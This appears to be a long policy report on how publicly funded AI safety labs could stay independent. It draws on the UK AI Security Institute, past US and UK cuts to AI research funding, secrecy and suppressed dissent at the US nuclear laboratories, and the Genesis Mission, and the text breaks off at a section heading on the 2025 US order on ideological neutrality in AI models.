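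Loss of control was also one of four areas in the 2023 plan, so by this crude count its place has not changed. Kyle also stressed in his letter of February 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Work on harm to society shrank, but the institute continued some of it, including a large study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*. The evidence supports a narrowing of the mission much better than an abandonment of safety.

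### Ties to the intelligence agencies

In September 2025 Adam Beaumont became the institute's interim director. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and with the defence ministry's laboratory. It shares information about AI capabilities with Britain's security partners, according to a March 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

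These ties bring expertise that a civilian research body would struggle to build, such as knowledge of how real attackers work. They also give the institute a second audience, for which its work can stay secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its time that work takes up. The institute still published under its interim director from GCHQ, who was in charge when the December 2025 report appeared.

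Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. This gave the institute direct access to the prime minister but put one of its technical leaders inside his political operation. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

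### Findings about named companies

The institute still reports problems in models from named companies. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American center. But the companies write these documents, so they control the wording and can leave things out. The institute's own comparison of open and closed models named the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

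The institute made its bluntest public statement in November 2026, while the American center's assessments remained unpublished. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the next day. The directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

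That is unwelcome news for every company building such systems, but it was useful to Burnham, who cited the letter to a parliamentary committee while arguing for an international agreement on AI. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government itself, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministries already use. None of the findings described here is of that kind.

Companies may have more influence over the institute than ministers do. The institute needs developers' permission to test a model before release, and in the June 2026 debate the government said it gets early access because developers respect it. Depending on their goodwill gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism. The government also does business with the companies. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In October 2026 OpenAI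 and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for using their models to support a new state biosecurity lab, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

Parliament has had less success getting the institute's attention. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting. The committee's chair complained in Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute did not respond until September and then offered a date when members would be away. The institute was changing departments that summer, which may explain the delay.

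### Why its course has been steadier

The institute's lack of regulatory power probably helps keep companies cooperative, since they have little reason to lobby against a tester that cannot block a release. But the American center has no such power either, so this cannot explain why the two bodies fared so differently.

Multi-year funding is a somewhat better candidate. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and their capital budgets until 2029–30, so the institute could hire and plan several years ahead. This protection was weak because DSIT called its own figures a guide and kept the right to move money away from work it considered disappointing. A longer budget would not have protected the center either, since its appropriation did not fall.

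Cross-party support explains more. The Conservatives founded the institute, and Labour kept it, planned to put it into law and eventually raised its budget. The American center began under a president whose AI order his successor revoked within days of taking office. Still, it is unclear whether British politicians actively support the institute or simply have no reason to attack it. Most of the companies it tests are foreign, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. A harsh finding is therefore much less of a political problem for a British government than for an American one that wants its companies to win a race with China. The institute also gives Britain influence abroad by coordinating the international network of government testing bodies.

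One case is not enough to separate these causes, and Britain has not yet had a government that wanted to abolish the institute. The next general election must take place by August 2029, before the institute's current spending plan ends. A hostile prime minister could replace its director or stop its reports about as easily as Burnham moved it to another department.

The institute is also cheap. The proposed European lab would cost more than a hundred times as much per year, giving ministers and rival departments far stronger reasons to interfere.

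## Cuts and military conditions in public funding of AI research since 1969

Testing models is cheap enough for a government to fund without much argument. Research that needs large computers costs more, and American and British AI researchers went through several rounds of funding cuts and new conditions long before frontier models existed. In the 1960s most American AI research depended on one funder, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). According to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, the agency turned AI from a few small projects into a large academic field.

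Early funding came with few conditions. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell, a founder of the field at Carnegie Mellon, later said that his group told the agency its plans in general terms and then did what it thought was right. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a later DARPA program, describe the drawbacks. A few universities got most of the money, and the officials who awarded it came from the same small circle as the researchers who received it. It was therefore reasonable for legislators to want more explanation.

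### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana attached the Mansfield Amendment to the annual defence authorization act, which became law on November 19, 1969. It limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function or operation. The Vietnam War had made military money in universities controversial, and Mansfield thought civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) should pay for basic research. Roland and Shiman call the amendment a ban on basic research. The National Research Council describes it more loosely, in a way that allows basic research with an obvious military use, so its effect depended heavily on how officials applied the test.

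The Defense Department applied the 1969 Mansfield Amendment cautiously. Lawrence Roberts, who then ran DARPA's computing office, recalled that the amendment created a lot of paperwork and pushed his office towards development work, because a program that mixed research and development was easier to defend. In its submissions to Congress, the office stressed what AI might achieve and played down the theory. The department transferred several basic computing programs to the National Science Foundation, and some members of Congress questioned AI research on games such as chess and checkers.

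Yet funding for the three leading universities, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, hardly fell. They mostly faced more demands for interim reports and tangible results. Congress repealed the amendment after a year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, then went further than the law required. For every proposal, he asked what was new, how DARPA would measure success and what the milestones were. The computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research at the start of the 1970s, but budgeted 42% for it in fiscal year 1980.

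Disappointment with results also contributed to the cuts, though the results were sometimes ambiguous. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand speech. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, at least came close to the targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed. The agency dropped the planned five-year follow-up. The amendment therefore explains the paperwork and the search for military uses better than it explains the cuts, which resulted more from Heilmeier's own views and from researchers promising too much.

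### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the cause was even less clearly political. The Science Research Council, a public body that funded university research, had helped pay for a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh University. By the early 1970s, the council worried that British AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to Bushell (2025), *Brain boxes*, an article by a Royal Society archivist. Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most US researchers used, according to the overview published with Lighthill (1973), *Lighthill Report*. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician with no expertise in AI, for an unbiased review.

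Lighthill found that factory automation had made real gains and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists. He thought "pure" AI research, most of which he believed aimed to build intelligent robots, had achieved little, and he doubted that AI was a valid field. The council let several researchers reply. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh department, defended its work and asked for more money. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, sided with Lighthill. Funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up.

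The review may have been less independent than it looked. Bushell reports that *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows the council gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about the findings it expected. If so, a funder worried about cost used an outside expert to support a decision it already favoured, and no minister needed to intervene. Arm's-length funding, in which public money passes through a body that stands between the government and the recipient's decisions, would protect a lab from ministers but not from a funder that acted this way.

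Historians disagree about how much the Lighthill report mattered in the United States. The National Research Council says it led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI program. Funding then moved away from robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute because it had specialized in that field. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

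### Strategic Computing

DARPA again spent heavily on AI in the 1980s, with military missions attached to the money. Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, wanted to rebuild basic research and believed that better chips and new computer designs had made AI ready for rapid progress. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied Kahn's plan to Ronald Reagan's defence buildup and to fears in Congress about Japan, which had announced a ten-year computing program in 1981. DARPA launched the Strategic Computing program in 1983, with a planned cost of $1 billion over ten years.

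The program had three military applications: an electronic assistant for air force pilots, a driverless land vehicle for the army, and a system to help the navy manage aircraft in battle. DARPA hoped they would interest the armed services in technology built on fundamental research. The National Research Council's figures for all federal AI funding, including Strategic Computing, show what happened to the balance:

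| Federal AI funding ($ millions) | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Applied share | 58% | 69% |

Applied research tripled and basic research almost doubled, so the military applications did not deprive basic research of funds. The field still depended heavily on DARPA's priorities, although the agency's share of the total fell from about 73% in 1984 to 68% in 1988. Strategic Computing also changed who did the work. About 60% of its money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

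The program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Contractors struggled to meet its most prominent milestones, and the companies that sold specialized AI computers lost their market to cheaper workstations. DARPA moved the parts that worked into a new program on high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling. The original program fell short mainly because its goals were very ambitious, though politics had encouraged that ambition. DARPA's leadership was also unstable, with seven directors, one of them acting, between 1983 and 1993, and the agency reorganized its computing office twice.

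DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the program's history, and its handling of the project bears on whether a publicly funded lab could publish freely. DARPA's agents insisted on a manuscript that the agency found acceptable, while Duke University, Roland's employer, wanted to promise only the historians' best effort. The second contract required approval before any publication. A new office director then withdrew the money because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland finished the book anyway and saw little sign of a cover-up, so DARPA apparently withdrew its support despite having little to hide.

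An earlier cut at the National Bureau of Standards was more clearly political. The bureau later became NIST, the parent of the American testing center. In 1950 it completed one of the country's first modern computers and hoped to become the government's center for computing expertise. It then lost much of its research money after debates over science policy and a controversy over battery additives, according to the National Research Council. These disputes were not about computers, but they ended the bureau's computing ambitions by the mid-1950s.

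### Grants and budgets since 2025

The cuts of 2025 had little to do with disappointing results either. On April 18, NSF, which funds much of American academic computer science, announced that it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including awards for research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. By that summer it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants. In October 2024, staff for Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had searched NSF awards for keywords and listed more than 3,400 grants, worth about $2 billion, that they considered ideological. A keyword search can easily catch technical work, because "bias", for example, is a standard term in statistics and machine learning.

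On August 7, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. Under the order, senior political appointees must review new funding announcements and discretionary grants. Where applicable, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Expert reviewers' recommendations are only advisory, and agencies must seek grant terms that let them cancel an award when it no longer fits their priorities.

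This test resembles the Mansfield Amendment but gives researchers less protection. Congress wrote the 1969 test, which concerned military use, and was able to repeal it a year later. The new test depends on one president's priorities, which can change at any time and will probably change with the next president. A safety lab could therefore lose such grants even if its work stayed the same.

There are also more political appointees to apply the test. NIH, the medical research agency, had no political appointees outside the Senate-confirmed posts for much of 2009 to 2021, and now has seven, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced*. The nonprofit also reports that officials check proposals for ideologically disfavoured terms, and that spending on new medical research is roughly $1 billion behind earlier years. At the Food and Drug Administration, staff scientists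 were told to withdraw peer-reviewed studies that had found no significant safety concerns with vaccines against COVID-19 and shingles. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be an order to withdraw a test result that contradicted an official's view of a model.

Interruptions in the federal budget also affected funding for AI research. During the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, NSF made almost no new awards. The president requested $3.9 billion for NSF for fiscal year 2026, about 57% less than the year before, but in January 2026 Congress approved $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3%. The 2027 budget is still unsettled, including the House committee's proposed 31% cut to science agencies.

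The National AI Research Resource shows how small publicly funded AI has remained. It is a shared pool of computing, data and models for researchers who cannot afford their own. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and with companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which contributed computing. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations center, for up to $35 million. The resource survived the change of president, partly because it costs little, but it relies on donations from the same industry a public lab is supposed to be independent from. The new administration has given higher priority to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science.

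### What unstable money does to a lab

A frontier lab would find swings in funding harder to absorb than a university department would. Its largest cost is computing, and the best prices and earliest deliveries usually go to customers who commit for several years. A US agency funded by one-year appropriations generally cannot promise later payments without special authority from Congress. Without that authority, the lab would have to rent computing for short periods, probably at higher prices.

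Long computing contracts turn a moderate budget cut into a severe one for researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has $1 billion a year and owes $600 million of it under a computing contract. It spends $250 million on staff and $150 million on everything else. A 20% cut removes $200 million, but the lab still owes the supplier the full $600 million. The money for staff and everything else therefore falls by half, from $400 million to $200 million.

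An expensive project can also face cuts because it takes a large share of its sponsor's budget. MIT's Whirlwind, an early digital computer, began as an $875,000 project. By 1949 it was using nearly 65% of the mathematics research budget of the Office of Naval Research. In 1951 the office planned to cut Whirlwind's funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000. The project survived because the air force needed computers for air defence, which became its new mission.

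Research staff are harder to replace than computers after a funding cut. DARPA ended its speech program in the mid-1970s and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the program at Carnegie Mellon, went to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems, which sold speech recognition software. DARPA began paying their company for speech research in 1986. The knowledge survived the gap because companies such as IBM thought they could build products from it. Safety research that no customer will pay for might not get this kind of commercial support, and the people who do it could move to commercial labs and work on something else.

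### How much Congress can repair

The main reply to these worries is that Congress often refuses the cuts a president proposes. NSF's 2026 budget is good evidence, since Congress restored nearly all of the money the president had proposed cutting. A lab's director could reasonably treat a president's request as a starting point for negotiation.

Congress restored NSF's total budget, but NSF still decides which grants to make under the new rules. The restored budget did not revive the grants NSF had cancelled, though some researchers won theirs back in court. Congress also took more than eight months after the first budget proposal to reverse the cut, long enough for a researcher with another offer to leave. The Defense Department kept the practices it had adopted under the Mansfield Amendment even after Congress repealed it. Congress also sometimes agrees to a cut, as it did in July 2025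 when it cancelled money for public broadcasting.

NSF is also better protected from cuts than a single lab would be, because it funds universities in every state and nearly every member of Congress has constituents who lose from a cut. A lab on one site would have a few strong defenders, but the rest of Congress could cut it with little harm to their own voters.

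## Secrecy and weapons work at the US nuclear laboratories

American AI researchers lost funding in the 1970s partly because officials saw too little military use in their work. The government valued the military use of the work at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico, so highly that it kept the work going after many of the scientists had lost their original reason for doing it. Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs for the Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime nuclear program. General Leslie Groves ran the project, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory, and the University of California managed it under contract.

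### Work that outlasted its purpose

Many scientists joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven project scientists in Chicago, described this fear as the main reason American scientists had pushed for the work. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but Los Alamos continued its work.

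Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave. He explained why forty years later in a memoir excerpted as *Rotblat Account*. He recalled that at a dinner in March 1944, Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, and Groves may have been giving only his own view. But the remark suggests that Groves had a different purpose in mind from many of the people working for him.

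When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that some of the reported conversations could not have happened, and the chief admitted the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once the German threat had ended.

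Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Officials therefore did not have to force many people to continue, but because Rotblat was barred from explaining his departure, his colleagues had no public example of someone who had stopped.

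### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago wrote the Franck Report in June 1945. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, in front of representatives of other countries, before considering its use on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. Even if no agreement was possible, they saw a reason to wait, because the first use would start an arms race and the United States needed another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile.

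Franck and colleagues also doubted that secrecy would protect the American lead. The basic science was widely known, and they expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the attack on Hiroshima.

The report came too late to shape the government's thinking. The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, had already concluded on June 1 that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four of the project's leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, then considered a demonstration, but wrote in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also told the committee that their colleagues disagreed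 on the question and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Franck group therefore lost at least partly because other scientists who knew their arguments disagreed with them.

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated July 17 and signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

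Truman never saw Szilard's petition, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Groves insisted that it go through official channels, which meant that it came to him. He did not pass it to the office of the Secretary of War until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Security rules had also limited the number of signatures. Most workers knew only what their own job required, and many did not know that they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, the military stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures.

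Prompt delivery of the petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind, since his advisers favoured using the bomb. The petition is still strong evidence of a weakness in channels for dissent, because the official whose project it criticized controlled its route to the president. A public AI lab would have the same weakness if its director could reach legislators only through the ministry.

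*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* records that on July 4, while Szilard was still seeking support for the petition, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for evidence he could use against him. Szilard was eminent enough to escape serious harm. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials meant to use the lists for retaliation. Many signers later failed to get the clearances they needed for weapons work, though others did not want such work.

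The army then censored the Franck Report, which the Chicago scientists wanted to publish in early 1946 to support a bill in Congress for civilian control of atomic energy. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, compared the original with the army's list of eight changes. Some removed technical hints. A censor changed "million" to "thousand" in a comparison with conventional rockets, probably because the larger number suggested a hydrogen bomb. Other cuts had no technical content. The army deleted a passage on the importance of how the United States first revealed the weapon to the world, and a stated fear that an early, unannounced attack would make the country look like a new Germany.

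Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds it hard not to conclude that most of the deletions were political. This comes close to political capture, because the army had a stake in the debate over civilian control and officials used a power meant to protect weapon designs to remove criticism of their own decisions.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Congress chose civilian control, and in 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories, but they remained closely tied to weapons work. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, the commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Such a weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its designers can make the explosion larger by adding more cheap fuel.

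The General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, met on October 29 and 30, 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. The committee thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Its main objection was that a bomb with no upper limit on its power could serve only to kill civilians in huge numbers. The same scientists favoured making more fissionable material and developing smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it is hard to dismiss them as opponents of nuclear arms in general.

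The military chiefs replied that the scientists were outside their jurisdiction and that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Truman appointed three officials to advise him, but one of them, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, bypassed the other two and sent him the chiefs' recommendation. By the time all three met Truman on January 31, 1950, he had made up his mind, and the meeting lasted seven minutes, according to an essay on the website of Oxford University Press.

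Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. His letter to the commission's chairman, described in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), restricted further official information about it. In March, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. That year the commission opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, largely to speed up this work.

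As the elected president, Truman had the authority to overrule the committee on the hydrogen bomb. The committee had doubted that the Soviets would have such a weapon within ten years, and they tested one in 1955. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government released the committee's advice in the 1970s, still judged the advice basically correct. The committee had asked the commission to declassify enough about the weapon for a public statement of policy, but in 1950 the public learned Truman's decision without seeing the committee's reasons for opposing it. The government's power to overrule scientists at a public lab may be legitimate even when keeping their advice secret is not.

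### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. Its charges concerned his past friendships with Communists, his false account of an approach about passing information to the Soviets, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer had to explain the 1949 advice and read aloud from its annexes. His main lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when the testimony became classified. The board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority's reasons included his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on June 29, one day before his consulting contract expired. Its majority cited his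 character and associations but not the hydrogen bomb.

Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, so the government had a real security question to examine. But officials had known most of the facts about his past for years and had cleared him in 1947. Since then, he had made powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. In December 2022 the Energy Department, the commission's successor, voided the 1954 decision to revoke his clearance and called the process flawed.

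The case shows that a government can exclude someone by withdrawing a security clearance, without dismissing them. Oppenheimer had a job elsewhere, and the commission could have let his contract lapse. Withdrawing his clearance shut him out of all secret discussions of nuclear policy, inside or outside the commission. Protection against dismissal would not have helped him. Similarly, the director of a public AI lab with a fixed term and a strong contract could keep the title but lose access to the lab's most important results if those results were classified.

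### How nuclear secrecy works

In the ordinary American system, information becomes classified when an official judges that releasing it would damage national security and marks it confidential, secret or top secret. Readers must have both the right clearance and a work-related need to know the contents.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material. This information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it until the government decides to release it. In principle the rule covers a physicist who works out a weapon design at home without government help, although it is unclear how far courts would enforce it against a private citizen.

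*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers similar limits on AI research, notes that physicists started nuclear secrecy. Before the Manhattan Project existed, Szilard and others persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany. The government then made secrecy a condition of using infrastructure that only it could supply. Researchers at an AI lab might likewise withhold some dangerous findings for good reason, and a ministry might later turn that practice into a rule that it alone controls.

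Secrecy can also stop people from finding mistakes. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction. The army had not told them enough about the material to recognize the danger. A visitor who knew both the physics and the plant noticed the error. Los Alamos then sent Feynman to explain the danger, and Oppenheimer told him to say that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the workers were told. Outside researchers who test AI models similarly need enough access to the models to catch a developer's mistakes.

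### Measuring the cost of secrecy

Research that secrecy prevented is hard to measure. Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent and Trademark Office put on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. An order stopped the office from examining the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or file for a patent abroad. Most orders were in fields important to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials (*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, 2019, an earlier version of the study). The office lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended, so Gross could follow the same firms and fields before, during and after secrecy.

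Firms that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected technical classes, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made inventions harder to bring to market and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940, according to *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019), a note from the American technology think tank ITIF. An application from 1940 could have stayed secret for about five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy accounts for the whole gap, each extra year of it reduced an invention's later influence by very roughly 3%.

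That last figure is a simplification, because inventions from 1940 and 1945 may have differed in other ways. Patent citations also miss much scientific influence, and the firms in the study had commercial reasons to avoid fields where they might lose their patent rights. Salaried researchers at a public lab would not, though they might avoid secret topics because they need publications for their careers. The finding about lost follow-on work probably applies better to public labs, since researchers there also cannot build on results they have not seen.

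Gross also found that the orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. The government can still issue such orders in peacetime under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose, publish or use their inventions, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

### The case for secrecy

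Secrecy may have helped keep Germany from building a bomb. German scientists wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, and relied on heavy water for the rest of the war. American physicists had found that graphite could work but withheld the result. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that publication might have shown the Germans their mistake. Secrecy lets errors persist on both sides, but a government at war may reasonably accept some errors in its own work to keep an enemy from correcting its mistakes.

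The risk of theft is the other main argument for secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. American and British intelligence identified him only after the first Soviet atomic test, according to *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010). His case supports tighter security, but it also shows the limits of clearances, because Fuchs had one. Rules that kept Oak Ridge workers from knowing what they were making did not stop him, since he worked among the bomb's designers.

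*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies these concerns to AI, suggesting that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of some algorithmic secrets, meaning methods that make powerful models cheaper to train or give them new abilities. It also calls for strong protection against theft. A public safety lab would need this protection more than most research bodies, particularly if it built dangerous models to study them. Someone who steals a trained model can run it on rented computers, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium and large factories.

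Nuclear secrecy worked best where the government employed nearly everyone with the relevant knowledge. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a paper on when disclosure helps defenders, rejects the nuclear system as a general model for computer security because much of the expertise lies outside the classified world. The same is true of frontier AI, which private companies dominate. Secrecy would also protect a shorter lead in AI. The Chicago scientists expected a nuclear lead of a few years, whereas the British testing institute recently estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability.

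A lab could disclose that a safeguard had failed but keep the method secret, as GAO did after its covert tests of chatbots. That would answer most of the argument about theft, but it would not satisfy an official who wanted to hide the failure. Such an official may not need classification to do so, as the halt to published tests at the American center showed.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department now oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, and leads the Genesis Mission, the government's largest program for applying AI to science. Donald Trump created the program on November 24, 2025, through Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The program aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade.

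The main tool is a shared platform that connects the government's supercomputers, datasets and AI models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as a closed-loop system for experiments. In such a loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, a robot or simulation carries it out, and the result guides the next proposal. The program does not include a public frontier lab. It relies partly on companies, and *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) names Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners.

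In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). On July 22, 2026, it chose 278 more projects from a $293 million call for proposals. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Companies and other partners pledged over $800 million, some of it possibly in kind. Google, for instance, pledged $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

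The same day, the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and planned over $1.3 billion after that. If both sums count towards the $5 billion, the department supplies about 30% of it.

The open research awards mostly fund civilian science. In October 2026 the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 larger projects. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists them, with subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy, rare-earth elements, enzymes and particle accelerators. None of the 12 projects is about making AI models safer. These awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Some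 of the smaller projects may touch on AI safety, but the department's three headline fields are energy, discovery science and national security.

The security work is more closely tied to the laboratories' old mission. The Defense Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, plan to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The NNSA also develops classified AI. Outsiders can count the university projects but cannot judge the size or results of the classified work, so any estimate of the balance between science and weapons work will probably understate the weapons share.

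A public safety lab inside this system would gain supercomputers, secure buildings and staff who know how to handle dangerous technology. It would also compete with weapons programs whose sponsors have larger budgets and can more easily argue that their work is urgent. The Defense Department could shift the lab's mission without taking it over, by paying for security projects while the safety budget stayed flat.

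Genesis depends heavily on the current administration. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads it, has said that it needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to last, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Critics say its goals are hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies. Gil's office is also reportedly diverting other research funds to the program, which he disputed in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If the reports are right, the department is funding Genesis at the expense of researchers in other fields by internal decision, which gives Congress less chance to object than a vote on the program would.

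## The 2025 US order on ideological neutrality in AI models

Officials can use secrecy to decide who reads a lab's results, and they can also try to control the answers an AI model gives. The US government already has rules on this for the models it buys. On July 23, 2025, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The companies that sell these models have many other customers, whereas a public safety lab would get all its money from the government.

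### The order's two principles

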